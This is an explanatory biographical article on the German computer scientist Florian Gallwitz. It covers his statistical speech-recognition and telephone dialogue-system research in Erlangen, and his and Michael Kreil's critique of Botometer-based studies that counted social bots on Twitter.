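# Florian Gallwitz: speech researcher, professor and critic of claims about AI

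## Who is Florian Gallwitz?

Florian Gallwitz is a German computer scientist and professor of computer science and media at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg in Bavaria. He began as a speech recognition researcher at the university in nearby Erlangen, where he took his doctorate and worked on telephone systems that could hold a simple conversation with a caller. He became more widely known from December 2018, when he began to argue that researchers who reported armies of "social bots" on Twitter had mostly counted real people. A social bot is an automated account that pretends to be a person and communicates to manipulate opinion. A talk summary on his speaker page, C3VOC's *Florian Gallwitz*, calls the methods of this research "ridiculous" and "pseudoscientific". C3VOC is the team that records events of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

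Gallwitz draws on his career for his authority on social bots. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement answering ten questions about social bots, Gallwitz (2020) attributed his early doubts to his expertise in pattern recognition and his experience building dialogue systems. He gained the academic part of both in Erlangen.

### Pattern recognition in Erlangen

The earliest dated record of his career comes from the Chair for Pattern Recognition at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). A German chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is both a professor's post and the research group the professor leads, where doctoral researchers do much of the work. FAU founded this one in 1975. It was the first chair at a German university dedicated to pattern recognition, according to FAU's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an anniversary interview with two later holders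 of the chair. Heinrich Niemann was the first holder and led it until 2005, according to FAU's profile of him.

Pattern recognition is the automatic conversion of measurements into a useful description. According to the chair's report for 2001, from FAU, a sensor delivers sampled values of a signal, and a program turns them into whatever symbolic description the application needs. With a camera as the sensor, the description may be a diagnosis from a sequence of medical images, or the name and position of a part that an assembly robot has to pick up. With a microphone, it may be the meaning of a sentence.

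Speech recognition turns sound from a microphone into words. It is hard because a word never sounds quite the same twice. Speakers differ, and one speaker will swallow a syllable in one sentence and pronounce it in the next. Joachim Hornegger, who held the chair after Niemann, recalled in the interview with FAU that the researchers once tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules, such as that a table has four legs. Andreas Maier, who holds the chair now, explained that this approach became less common in speech recognition because a linguist may know how a word should sound in ideal conditions, but people don't always say it that way. Statistical methods rely instead on which sounds tend to occur together.

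Recognisers of the 1990s applied the same idea to the order of words. A statistical language model was a table of probabilities for which word follows which. If a recogniser could not tell from the sound whether a caller had said "to" or "two", it could use the table to choose, since "to" is much more likely after "a ticket". Gallwitz's earliest listed work, *Combining stochastic and linguistic language models for recognition of spontaneous speech* (Eckert, Gallwitz and Niemann, 1996), was presented at a conference in Atlanta in May 1996 and describes a recogniser that combined a statistical language model with more traditional linguistic models. The paper gives the Erlangen chair as their address, so Gallwitz had joined the chair by then, though he may have done so some time before.

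Their recogniser was one component of a spoken dialogue system, a program that holds a spoken conversation with a user to complete a task. RWTH Aachen's *Spoken Dialogue Systems*, an introduction from another German university with research in the field, mentions train and flight information, ticket reservations and home banking as typical tasks. Such a system works as a chain:

- Speech recognition turns the caller's voice into words.
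- Language processing works out what the words ask for.
- A dialogue model decides what the system should say or ask next.
- Information retrieval finds the answer, for example a departure time.
- Speech synthesis reads the answer out.

Speech recognition comes first, so a mistake there can affect every later step. If the recogniser gets the name of a station wrong, even a faultless search of the timetable will return the wrong train. The recogniser also faces the hardest conditions, because callers speak freely and without pauses, over both fixed lines and mobile phones.

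The Erlangen chair opened its own telephone dialogue system, EVAR, to the public in 1993. In *Telephone-based speech dialog systems*, Haas, Gallwitz and colleagues (2005) call it the first publicly accessible system in the world that understood natural language and was mixed-initiative, meaning that both the caller and the machine could steer the conversation. This claim comes from people with ties to the chair. Besides Gallwitz, two of the paper's five authors, Huber and Warnke, had been on its staff until February 2001.

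Gallwitz earned the degree of *Dr.-Ing.* (doctor of engineering) with a dissertation at Erlangen, which the German National Library dates to 2001 and lists as a book published in 2002. The Berlin publisher Logos brought out the book, *Integrated stochastic models for spontaneous speech recognition*, as the sixth volume of a series on pattern recognition. It is in English and has 184 pages. "Stochastic" here means roughly "statistical", and spontaneous speech is unscripted speech.

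Gallwitz had probably left the chair's staff by the time of his doctorate. FAU's report for 2001 lists more than thirty people, including those who left during the year, and he is not among them.

### Commercial dialogue systems

The years after his doctorate are the least documented part of Gallwitz's career. In the 2020 statement he mentions developing dialogue systems both in academic research and in a commercial setting, but names no employer. His publications are consistent with this account. The CSAuthors database's bibliography *Florian Gallwitz* lists five papers from 2004 and 2005, all on telephone dialogue systems. Several are plainly about systems in daily use, including one on the automated switchboard of the car rental company Sixt. *Experiences with Commercial Telephone-based Dialogue Systems* (Nöth, Horndasch and colleagues, 2004), with Gallwitz as third author, drew on three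 systems that companies had already put into service.

The entry *Sympalog Voice Solutions GmbH* in FAU's research database links that private Erlangen company to the 2004 paper and to three others from 2003 and 2004. Gallwitz co-wrote one of the four papers, and only Elmar Nöth and Jürgen Haas co-wrote all of them. The entry does not show which author belonged to the company, and co-writing a paper is weak evidence of belonging to it. Nöth, for example, had been on the staff of the Erlangen chair since 1985.

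Gallwitz therefore either worked at Sympalog or wrote with somebody who did. His own remark about commercial development makes the first quite possible, but the evidence does not establish his job title or dates, or whether he helped to found the company, joined it or advised it from outside.

### The professorship in Nuremberg

His publication list has no entries from 2006 to 2013. He may have done more work in industry during those years, begun a teaching post, or both. The publications listed from 2014 onward are not about speech.

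Gallwitz signed the statement of February 2020 as a professor at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg. Science Media Center Germany, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, lists the same post in its profile *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz* and gives his subject as Medieninformatik. Neither document includes the year of his appointment or a list of his courses.

In Bavaria today, a *Technische Hochschule* is a university of applied sciences with a strong technical side, though a hundred years ago the term meant a technical university. It prepares students for professional practice, and its professors teach considerably more hours than their colleagues at a university such as Erlangen. According to *Anmeldung*, a page on its website, TH Nürnberg has more than 13,000 students and offers practice-oriented teaching and interdisciplinary research. In keeping with this practical purpose, Bavarian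 law normally requires candidates for professorships at these institutions to have several years of professional practice, part of it outside higher education, as well as academic qualifications. Commercial work on dialogue systems is the sort of experience required.

His research areas in these years have to be read from the titles of his papers. Of the 31 publications in the *Florian Gallwitz* bibliography, 22 date from 1996 to 2005 and concern speech and dialogue. The remaining nine, from 2014 to 2022, are more varied:

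| Subject | Papers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules in infrared and electroluminescence images | 4 | 2016–2021 |
| Small drones that land by camera or follow a person | 2 | 2014–2015 |
| Walking and obstacle avoidance in a humanoid robot | 1 | 2015 |
| Smartphone input by projector and camera | 1 | 2014 |
| The validity of bot studies that use Botometer | 1 | 2022 |

Most of this work is still pattern recognition in the Erlangen sense, although it uses cameras instead of microphones. Niemann's chair had always worked on both images and speech. For its twenty-fifth anniversary it built a robot, Mobsy, that waited by the lifts on the ninth floor, recognised arriving guests and answered their questions about the chair's work.

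Unlike the others, the 2022 paper is about other people's research. It originated in December 2018, when German media reported that social bots had sent 28 percent of the tweets in the debate on the United Nations migration pact, a figure from an unpublished study by the Berlin company Botswatch. Gallwitz voiced his doubts in press and radio interviews that month, which he says is when he became seriously interested in the subject.

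### Classifiers and the bot question

His work on solar modules helps explain the technical side of that dispute. An electroluminescence image shows the faint light that a solar cell gives off when a current runs through it, and damaged areas stay dark. One of the 2018 papers is about automatically classifying defective cells in such images. A program that does this is a classifier, which sorts items into classes, here "defective" and "intact", based on features it measures.

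A classifier can flag an intact cell as defective, which is a false positive, or pass a defective cell as intact, which is a miss. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also flags more intact cells. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, and measuring how often each occurs requires comparing the classifier's results with cases where the truth is known.

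The same two errors arise with accounts on Twitter. Botometer, a classifier from US researchers that many social bot studies relied on, scored accounts by how bot-like they were. Gallwitz reported false positives among journalists, members of the Bundestag and the US Congress, and Nobel laureates. His example of a miss was @big_ben_clock, which had announced the strokes of the London bell for ten years. The account is plainly automated, so a detector of automation ought to catch it. It is not a social bot, however, because it does not pose as a person or try to sway anyone.

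The harm from false positives depends on prevalence, the true share of a class in the population. Suppose that 100 accounts out of 10,000 are bots, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 humans, or 495 people. About 85 percent of the flagged accounts then belong to people. A researcher who counted the flagged accounts as bots would report 585, almost six times the true number. If there were no bots, the same detector would still flag 500 accounts.

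Gallwitz's claim to expertise covers both detecting bots and building bots that can converse. Deciding from an account's measured behaviour whether it is a bot is a pattern recognition problem of the same form as deciding from an image whether a solar cell is defective. A bot that argued with people about politics would be a dialogue system without the narrow task that keeps a telephone system manageable. It would have to understand whatever people wrote and reply sensibly.

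When Gallwitz took up the subject in December 2018, his work on classification was current, with two papers on solar cells that year, but his last listed paper on dialogue systems was thirteen years old. That gap matters little for his objection to the detectors, because anyone can test his objection by looking at the accounts a detector has flagged. It matters more for his judgement of what a conversational program could do, which depended on how well he had kept up with a field in which he no longer published.

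## What did his work on speech recognition and dialogue systems achieve?

Gallwitz's main technical result was a speech recogniser that marked where phrases ended while it was still identifying the words, which made its word recognition slightly more accurate. His dissertation, *Integrated stochastic models for spontaneous speech recognition*, addresses unplanned speech, in which people pause, say "uh", slur, break off in the middle of a word and use names that are new to the program. Recognisers of the time produced only a string of words from such speech. Gallwitz argues in the abstract that an exact transcript is often not the goal, because a program that has to act on a sentence needs a result it can interpret.

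Unplanned speech also led to many more errors. Eckert, Kuhn and colleagues (1993) reported in *A spoken dialogue system for German intercity train timetable inquiries* that the Erlangen recogniser made fewer than 8 errors per 100 words when speakers read sentences aloud, but about 26 when they were not reading.

### How a recogniser chose its words

For a recorded sound X, a recogniser of the 1990s looked for the word sequence W that was most probable given that sound. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, rewrites this quantity:

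p(W|X) = p(X|W) · p(W) / p(X)

The sound X is the same whichever words the program considers, so p(X) does not affect their ranking. The recogniser therefore chose the word sequence W with the largest p(X|W) · p(W). Here p(X|W) measures how well the sound fits the words, and p(W) measures how likely someone is to say those words in that order.

Hidden Markov models supplied the first factor. A hidden Markov model is a chain of states, each with its own probabilities for what a short slice of sound, typically ten milliseconds, will look like. The model either stays in the same state or moves on with each new slice, so the same chain can match both a slow "Monday" and a fast one. The states are called "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and has to infer them from it.

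A statistical language model supplied the second factor. The simplest version, a bigram model, uses only the preceding word. It estimates the probability of "Monday" after "on" by dividing the number of times "on Monday" occurs in the training text by the number of times "on" occurs. A pair that never occurs would get a probability of zero, so developers reserve a little probability for such pairs. The Erlangen recogniser used a bigram model to build a network of plausible word sequences, then chose among them with a model that used the preceding three words.

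Transcribing recorded dialogues was expensive, and the Erlangen train timetable system had only about 60,000 transcribed words to learn from. The researchers therefore grouped words into categories, such as cities. The language model learned how often any city follows "to" and, separately, how common each city is. In their 1996 paper, Eckert and colleagues also changed the language model according to the system's last question. If the system had just asked for a departure time, for example, the model could assign a higher probability to an hour than to a city. They reported a significant drop in errors.

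### Phrase boundaries as words

*Integrated Recognition of Words and Phrase Boundaries* (Gallwitz, Batliner and colleagues, 1998) uses a German example to show how a string of words alone can lose a speaker's meaning. "Ich will. Sie nicht." means "I want to. You don't." Without the full stop after "will", it means "I don't want you." A listener can tell the two apart by prosody (the melody, timing and loudness of speech) and often by a pause.

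A pause alone is an unreliable sign of a phrase boundary, however. *Language models beyond word strings* (Nöth, Batliner and colleagues, 2001), which Gallwitz co-wrote, gives figures from Verbmobil, a publicly funded German project to translate spoken conversations about appointments. Only 59 percent of the phrase boundaries in the project's recordings came with a pause or a sound such as a breath or "um". A third of these pauses and sounds fell where there was no boundary.

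Verbmobil already had a classifier that looked for boundaries once the recogniser had finished. It was very useful to the next component, the parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence: the parser ran 92 percent faster and produced 96 percent fewer alternative readings. But boundaries found at that stage came too late to help with the words. Gallwitz and his co-authors put them into the search itself. They added the boundary to the language model as if it were a word and gave it hidden Markov models of its own. Between any two words, the recogniser then weighed three possibilities:

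- The next word continues the phrase. The recogniser uses the ordinary probability, p(next word | current word).
- A boundary comes between the words, with or without a pause. The recogniser multiplies p(boundary | current word) by p(next word | boundary).
- The speaker pauses or says "um" in the middle of a phrase. The recogniser multiplies a constant probability for the interruption by p(next word | current word), so the interruption has no effect on which word it expects next.

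Nöth and his co-authors work through the example "okay — Tuesday at — eleven o'clock", where the dashes mark silences. The first silence is a boundary, so the recogniser predicts "Tuesday" as the start of a phrase rather than from "okay". The second is a hesitation, so the recogniser still predicts "eleven" from "at".

This helps because words on either side of a boundary are less closely related. In the Verbmobil test data, 14 percent of neighbouring word pairs within a phrase had never occurred in the training data, compared with 38 percent of pairs across a boundary. A conventional language model gives unseen pairs a low probability, so its probabilities for the correct words at the start of a phrase are systematically too low. The 2001 paper credits other researchers with the idea that sentence structure could improve recognition. Gallwitz contributed a way to use this idea without rebuilding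 the recogniser or adding a processing step.

### The results on Verbmobil data

To train the language model, the researchers marked boundaries in written transcripts without listening to the recordings. This was quick and took little effort, but the labels showed where boundaries belonged grammatically rather than where a listener would hear them.

The training data for the 1998 experiment consisted of 11,714 turns, a turn being everything one speaker says before the other replies. They contained 258,956 words and 36,039 boundaries. The test data had 268 turns with 4,783 words and 768 boundaries. The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and superfluous words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. The 2001 paper repeated the comparison with a better recogniser:

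| Measure | Words only | Words and boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, 1998 | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| Computing time per second of speech, 1998 | 18.2 s | 18.0 s |
| Word error rate, 2001 | 23.8% | 22.9% |
| Computing time per second of speech, 2001 | 4.1 s | 4.0 s |

Both times the new method removed about 4 percent of the errors without extra computation. In 1998 this meant about 62 fewer errors in the whole test, or one fewer for every 77 words, which few users would notice. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference. The similar gain in 2001 makes it less likely that the improvement was due to chance, though both experiments used Verbmobil data.

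The boundaries themselves were probably more useful to the rest of the system. In the 1998 test, the recogniser found roughly 572 of the 768 boundaries, a recall of 74.5 percent. It also reported about 184 false ones, so 75.7 percent of the boundaries it reported were correct (its precision). The separate Verbmobil classifier, which used 276 prosodic features and a language model, did about as well on the same word sequences, with 75.1 percent precision and 74.7 percent recall.

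Gallwitz and colleagues called this surprising, since their recogniser used no prosodic features at all. They also tried several ways of adding such features, but none brought a significant improvement. They attributed this to the labels, which came from written grammar and which a language model can predict well from the words alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of prosody in general. A test against boundaries that listeners had marked by ear might have turned out differently. The researchers also had not found a satisfactory way to train the neural network that was to supply the prosodic evidence.

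*Integrated recognition of words and prosodic phrase boundaries* (Gallwitz, Niemann and colleagues, 2002), the journal article that followed, included a recogniser that did use acoustic evidence of boundaries. Its abstract reports the same 4 percent reduction in errors and concludes that the separate classifier had become unnecessary for this task. The dissertation's abstract goes further than the 1998 paper, stating that additional prosodic information can also reduce word errors. Neither abstract gives a separate figure for the benefit of prosody, and the overall gain in the article is no larger than the gain without prosodic features.

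### Words missing from the vocabulary

The dissertation also deals with words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. Such a recogniser could only return words in its vocabulary, so it replaced an unknown word with known ones that sounded similar. Gallwitz, Nöth and Niemann (1996), in *A Category Based Approach for Recognition of Out-of-Vocabulary Words*, give the example of a caller who says "I want to go from Sussex" to a system without Sussex in its vocabulary. The system might recognise this as "I want to go at six" and ask the caller to confirm a departure at six o'clock, and the caller would have no way of knowing what went wrong.

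The researchers solved this by adding a placeholder for unknown words to each open-ended category. The recogniser could then return "I want to go to" followed by a label meaning "unknown city", so the rest of the system would at least have the category of the missing word. Complete categories, such as the days of the week, needed no placeholder. To estimate how often a new city or surname would turn up, the researchers went through the recorded calls in order and counted each word that would have been new at that point. In the recent calls, the rate for cities was about 2.4 percent.

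Across all words, unknown words became more frequent over time, even though the vocabulary had grown from 1,110 to 1,558 words. This reflected a change in callers. The first had mostly been friends of the developers, who knew what the system could handle. After newspapers printed the telephone number, people who knew little about speech recognition called.

All the placeholders shared one crude sound model, so the recogniser had only the surrounding words to tell it whether an unknown word was a city or a surname. *Semantic Processing of Out-of-Vocabulary Words in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Boros, Aretoulaki and colleagues, 1997), which Gallwitz co-wrote, reported that the recogniser detected only 23.7 percent of unknown words. It chose the right category for 94 percent of those, so it labelled about 22 in every 100 unknown words correctly. Of the words it flagged as unknown, 69 percent were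 false positives.

The false positives added little to the word error rate, because most occurred where the recogniser would have made a mistake anyway. In the 1996 experiment the rate fell from 22.9 to 21.5 percent. Part of that gain came from the scoring, which counted "unknown" as the correct answer for an unknown word, an answer the old recogniser could not give. Unknown words made up 5.3 percent of the test, and the new recogniser caught about 15 percent of them, which would account for roughly 0.8 of the 1.4 percentage points. The scoring is reasonable, since a system can do more with a word marked as unknown than with the name of the wrong city, but the improvement on ordinary words was smaller than the overall figure suggests.

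### EVAR and the commercial systems

EVAR, the timetable system for German intercity trains introduced in section one, combined much of this work. Its name abbreviates the German words for recognising, understanding, answering and asking back. EVAR extracted the destination from a sentence such as "I would like to go to Frankfurt" and stored it as a labelled value. It then asked for the departure city, date or time if any of these were missing.

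While the public could phone the system, the Erlangen researchers recorded 1,092 dialogues with 10,556 utterances, which averaged fewer than four words each. Using these recordings, Boros and colleagues found that EVAR extracted 93.8 percent of the relevant information from perfect transcripts, but only 73.2 percent from the recogniser's output. Most of the misunderstandings therefore came from recognition errors. The unknown-word method raised the share extracted from the recogniser's output to about 75 percent.

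Boros and her co-authors also describe how EVAR should handle a caller who wants to go to Brussels, which was not in its database. The older version would have picked a German city that sounded similar and left the caller to object. The new one warns that the city may not be covered and asks the caller to repeat it, in case the recogniser has wrongly flagged it as unknown. It then asks for the spelling. If the city is still unknown, it explains that the database covers only German cities and offers a different query. Callers had not yet used this version when the paper appeared, so the paper gives no evidence that more calls succeeded.

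EVAR combined parts trained on data with parts built by hand. Training on recordings and transcripts set the probabilities in the hidden Markov models and the statistical language model. People wrote the grammar that turned words into meaning, the dictionary entry for an unknown city and the steps the dialogue could take. They also defined the word categories that Gallwitz's method relied on. Deployed systems of the period usually used hand-written rules for the understanding stage. These rules made a system predictable, but a system for cinema programmes needed its own rules.

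If EVAR was the first public system of its kind, as Haas and colleagues claim, it was first by a narrow margin. Another paper from the institute dates EVAR's opening to January 1994 rather than 1993. *A realtime prototype of an automatic inquiry system* (Oerder and Aust, 1994) described a rival from the electronics company Philips. The Philips system gave train connections between 1,200 German cities and let callers speak freely without instructions.

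Gallwitz took this line of work to the Erlangen company Sympalog, where he was working by 2001, according to that year's paper on language models. Dictation software can spend several minutes adapting to a speaker's voice, but a telephone system has only seconds. In a 2001 patent application from the company, *Anpassung eines Sprachantwortsystems an Anrufer und/oder Störungen*, Gallwitz, Nöth and Warnke proposed using the caller's number to look up settings before the conversation began. A Nuremberg area code could narrow the choice of cinemas, and a mobile number could switch the recogniser to settings for poorer sound. The application cites Sympalog's FränKi, a telephone service that gave cinema information for the Nuremberg region.

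In their 2004 paper, Nöth and colleagues discuss three systems in commercial use: the automated switchboard of a large German company, a film information line for the country's largest multiplex cinema, and an information service on the Bundesliga, the top German football league. Like EVAR, all three were mixed-initiative, so callers could give, for example, the film, the day and the town in a single sentence at almost any point, whereas a conventional telephone menu accepts one word or key press per question. Companies paid for these systems, which shows that the technology was good enough for narrow tasks outside the laboratory. However, this account comes from the systems' developers, and the paper's abstract gives no figures for how many calls succeeded.

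Researchers in Erlangen were still working on the unknown-word problem in 2016. *How to Add Word Classes to the Kaldi Speech Recognition Toolkit* brought word categories to Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit. Hand-made categories reduced errors slightly. Adding models for parts of words helped to detect and classify unknown words without worsening recognition of known ones.

### What replaced these methods

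Neural networks have since taken over most of this work. Many recognisers in use in 2025 and 2026 consist of a single network that converts sound into text. Developers train it on recordings paired with transcripts, and if the transcripts contain punctuation and capital letters, the network learns to produce those too. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, in this way on 680,000 hours of audio. These networks output punctuation marks in the same sequence as the words, much as Gallwitz's recogniser did with phrase boundaries. That similarity is not evidence of influence, because the transcripts already included punctuation and the developers didn't need hand-marked boundaries or a special model of pauses.

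The networks also handle unknown words differently. They usually build text from fragments of words, so they can write a name that never occurred in training, though they may misspell it. They no longer need a placeholder for unknown cities to transcribe "Brussels", but a timetable system still has to detect that Brussels is missing from its database.

A network trained on tidied transcripts tends to leave out hesitations such as "uh" and repeated words. That suits someone dictating a letter better than someone who needs an exact record of what a witness said. Unlike the older recognisers, such networks also sometimes produce whole fluent sentences that nobody spoke, particularly during silences.

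Some speech recognisers still use a separate language model. In a thesis from RWTH Aachen, Michel (2026) investigates how to integrate language models more tightly into recognisers. One reason for doing so is that good recordings with transcripts are scarce and expensive, while a language model needs only text. Researchers also still study prosody. *Cross layer models for conversational speech*, a thesis from Graz, brings together a decade of work on how pronunciation and prosody vary in spontaneous conversation, to help recognise such speech better.

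## What did he find when he checked studies of social bots?

Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, a Berlin data journalist, inspected 230 Twitter accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots and found no social bots among them. Five of the accounts used automation, for example to post job offers or links to travel articles, but none of the five tried to sway anyone.

Gallwitz and Kreil began with Botswatch's figure of 28 percent for the debate on the UN migration pact. *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* reports that the company cited data privacy and would not give details of the accounts. Without the account names, nobody outside Botswatch could check the figure.

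Gallwitz then asked publicly for an example of a social bot. One of his appeals on Twitter, on 18 December 2018, had more than 80,000 views. He also asked researchers who had published on the subject. Kreil had already criticised the methods of bot research in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2017. Gallwitz came across Kreil's results while looking into Botswatch, and the two began to work together.

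Gallwitz and Kreil published *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* on 3 June 2019, in German and English. It mainly criticized *Social bots in election campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019), a study of the 2017 German election. Keller and Klinger had used Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties and classed roughly 83,000 of about 838,000 followers (9.9 percent) as social bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples, Tobias Keller sent them four accounts. All four belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics, and Gallwitz and Kreil saw no sign that any was automated.

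Ulrike Klinger had defended a similar estimate that spring in Freie Universität Berlin's *Dangerous Loudspeakers* (2019), where she said that algorithms controlled 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts. She explained that some of these bots only inflated follower counts, while others joined discussions and were often hard to recognise as programs. If she was right about the second kind, a failure to recognise bots would be weak evidence that there were none.

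### Why counting flagged accounts does not measure prevalence

Botometer began as BotOrNot, which researchers at Indiana University and the University of Southern California released in May 2014. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a public service that compared more than a thousand features of a Twitter account with those of known bots. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human".

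Some of those labels were doubtful. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil traced the largest group of "bots" in the training data to a collection of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected these accounts had called them "content polluters" and had not claimed they were automated.

Botometer's scores ran from 0 to 5. In a typical study, researchers collected the accounts that had tweeted about a topic, chose a threshold, often 2.5, and reported the share above it as the share of bots. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that this is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible labels an account with features x as a bot only if

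p(bot) · p(x|bot) > (1 − p(bot)) · p(x|human)

Here p(x|bot) is how common those features are among bots, p(x|human) is how common they are among humans, and p(bot) is the prevalence of bots. If half of all accounts are bots, the features need only be more common among bots than among humans. If 15 percent are bots, the features must be 5.7 times as common among bots, and if 1 percent are, 99 times. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming a prevalence, which is what the study is supposed to measure. Botometer also offered a second score that assumed a prevalence of 15 percent. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the results by hand.

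Raw counts also include the false positives described in section one. If 1 percent of accounts are bots, and a detector flags 80 percent of bots and 10 percent of humans, it flags 10.7 percent of all accounts, but only about 7 percent of those are bots.

Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, however, without knowing the prevalence beforehand. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. The calculation needs the flagged share (0.107), the share of bots that the detector catches (0.8) and the share of humans that it rightly leaves alone (0.9):

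prevalence = (0.107 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.7 = 1%

The circularity argument therefore holds against raw counts, which most of the disputed studies reported, but it does not show that a classifier can never help to measure prevalence. Gallwitz and Kreil limit the strict version of their argument to unvalidated results. But they also conclude that there is "little hope" for Botometer or similar tools, and that conclusion requires evidence about the tools' error rates.

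The correction is fragile, because the error rates have to hold for the population under study. If the detector in the example really flagged 12 percent of humans and the researcher still assumed 10, the corrected estimate would be 3.8 percent instead of 1. Gallwitz and Kreil found far larger differences than that when they ran Botometer on groups of real people:

| Group | Date | Flagged as bots |
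|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

They suspected that Botometer's developers had added the members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement for that group would not extend to people outside the training data.

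Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that such tests are unrepresentative, because social media teams typically run the accounts of public figures. Two of the six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped to develop Botometer. Their objection is fair if someone uses the 47 percent as a general error rate, and Gallwitz and Kreil themselves write that hand-picked lists cannot provide one. But false positive rates varied between groups from 0.4 to 35.9 percent in a single month, so a researcher would not know which rate to use in the correction.

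Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) independently reached a similar result with a more careful design in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected daily Botometer scores over three months in 2019 for 4,134 accounts, including German and US politicians, openly declared bots and a set that Botometer's developers had labelled. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted the data so that 15 percent of accounts were bots and applied Keller and Klinger's unusually strict threshold of 3.8. Humans made up 41 percent of the flagged accounts, and Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, they made up 76 percent of the flagged accounts.

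Those shares depend on the assumption that 15 percent of accounts are bots. If only 1 percent were bots, the same error rates would mean that about 92 percent of the accounts flagged in the full data set were human. Among the newly collected bots, 27 percent also scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a study's result could depend on the day the researchers ran it.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found partial automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still recommended using Botometer, but as one step in a process that includes checking accounts by hand.

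### Inspecting the flagged accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil checked two published studies this way. Keller and Klinger had not shared their list of bots, so Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers again in May 2019. They found 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once. Botometer scored 270,572 of these above 3.8, or 51.8 percent, compared with 9.9 percent in the original study. A fivefold rise in real bots within 20 months is hard to believe, so the jump suggests that the scoring had changed more than the followers had.

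They sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. They examined when each account tweeted, which apps sent the tweets, what the tweets contained and how the account interacted with other users. They judged none of the accounts to be a bot.

The accounts also contained clues to what had misled Botometer. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Many others had been inactive for months or years. A local branch of the conservative CDU had posted to Twitter through the share buttons on Facebook and Instagram, and six users had let a mobile game post their progress.

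A sample without bots does not prove that there are none. As a rule of thumb, if none of n randomly chosen accounts is a bot, the true share is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For a sample of 109, that limit is about 2.75 percent, so there could be up to roughly 7,400 bots among the flagged accounts. That would be 1.4 percent of all the followers scored, still far below Keller and Klinger's estimate.

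A bigger gap is that Gallwitz and Kreil did not check any of the accounts that Botometer rated as human. Their best guess of zero social bots among the followers assumed that Botometer did no worse than a random number generator. Their own figures make that assumption doubtful. At the usual threshold of 2.5, Botometer flagged 67 percent of the party followers but, in a separate test that month, only 39 percent of the bots collected by Botwiki, a website that preserves creative Twitter bots. Political bots might score differently from Botwiki's, but a detector with this record could easily rate more bots as human than as bots.

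Inspection can also miss a bot that imitates people well. It reveals least about accounts with a single tweet, since there is hardly anything to inspect. A passive bot of the kind Klinger described, made only to follow a party, might look just like one of these accounts, and a bot that had never tweeted would not have been in the sample.

The second check avoided some of these problems. Adam Dunn and colleagues had studied how often 53,188 US Twitter users encountered vaccine-critical posts from bots, and they shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. All the accounts had tweeted about vaccines, so the list could not include long-inactive users. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed, and they judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human, with no sign of automation.

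This is stronger evidence than the party sample, because they could often identify the person. The supposed bots included a paediatrician in California, an economist at the RAND Corporation and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two people were on the list because the word "vaccinations" appeared in an appeal they had shared for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

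The other five accounts used some automation. Three belonged to a hospital doctor who used a service to send tweets, a Dutch site for research jobs, and a site about pit bulls. Another repeated every tweet with the hashtag #GreenEnergy, and the fifth passed on travel news to six followers.

From this sample, Gallwitz and Kreil estimated that the study had counted about 190,000 humans as bots. Their estimate treats the 11 missing accounts as if they were like the rest, although Twitter may have removed some of them for being bots. If all 11 were bots, the number of humans would be about 174,000. The error does little harm to Dunn's main conclusion that bots played a limited role, because if most of the supposed bots were people, the real role of bots was probably even smaller.

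Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that had checked Botometer's results by hand. In a study of vaccine opinions, 67 of 68 flagged accounts were human. In a study of the debate about masks, researchers inspected 500 randomly chosen users and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29 of them. The mask study is especially useful because its sample included accounts that Botometer had rated as human. By the same rule of thumb, recognisable bots made up less than 0.6 percent of the users in that debate.

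### The replies from bot researchers

The dispute is partly about what counts as a bot. Cresci and colleagues use the term for any account that is wholly or partly automated, and they accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of judging Botometer by a different definition from its own. They also complain that the two changed their criteria within the paper and published no rules for labelling accounts. They say Gallwitz and Kreil wrongly counted some accounts as human even though these posted automatically from news feeds or other apps.

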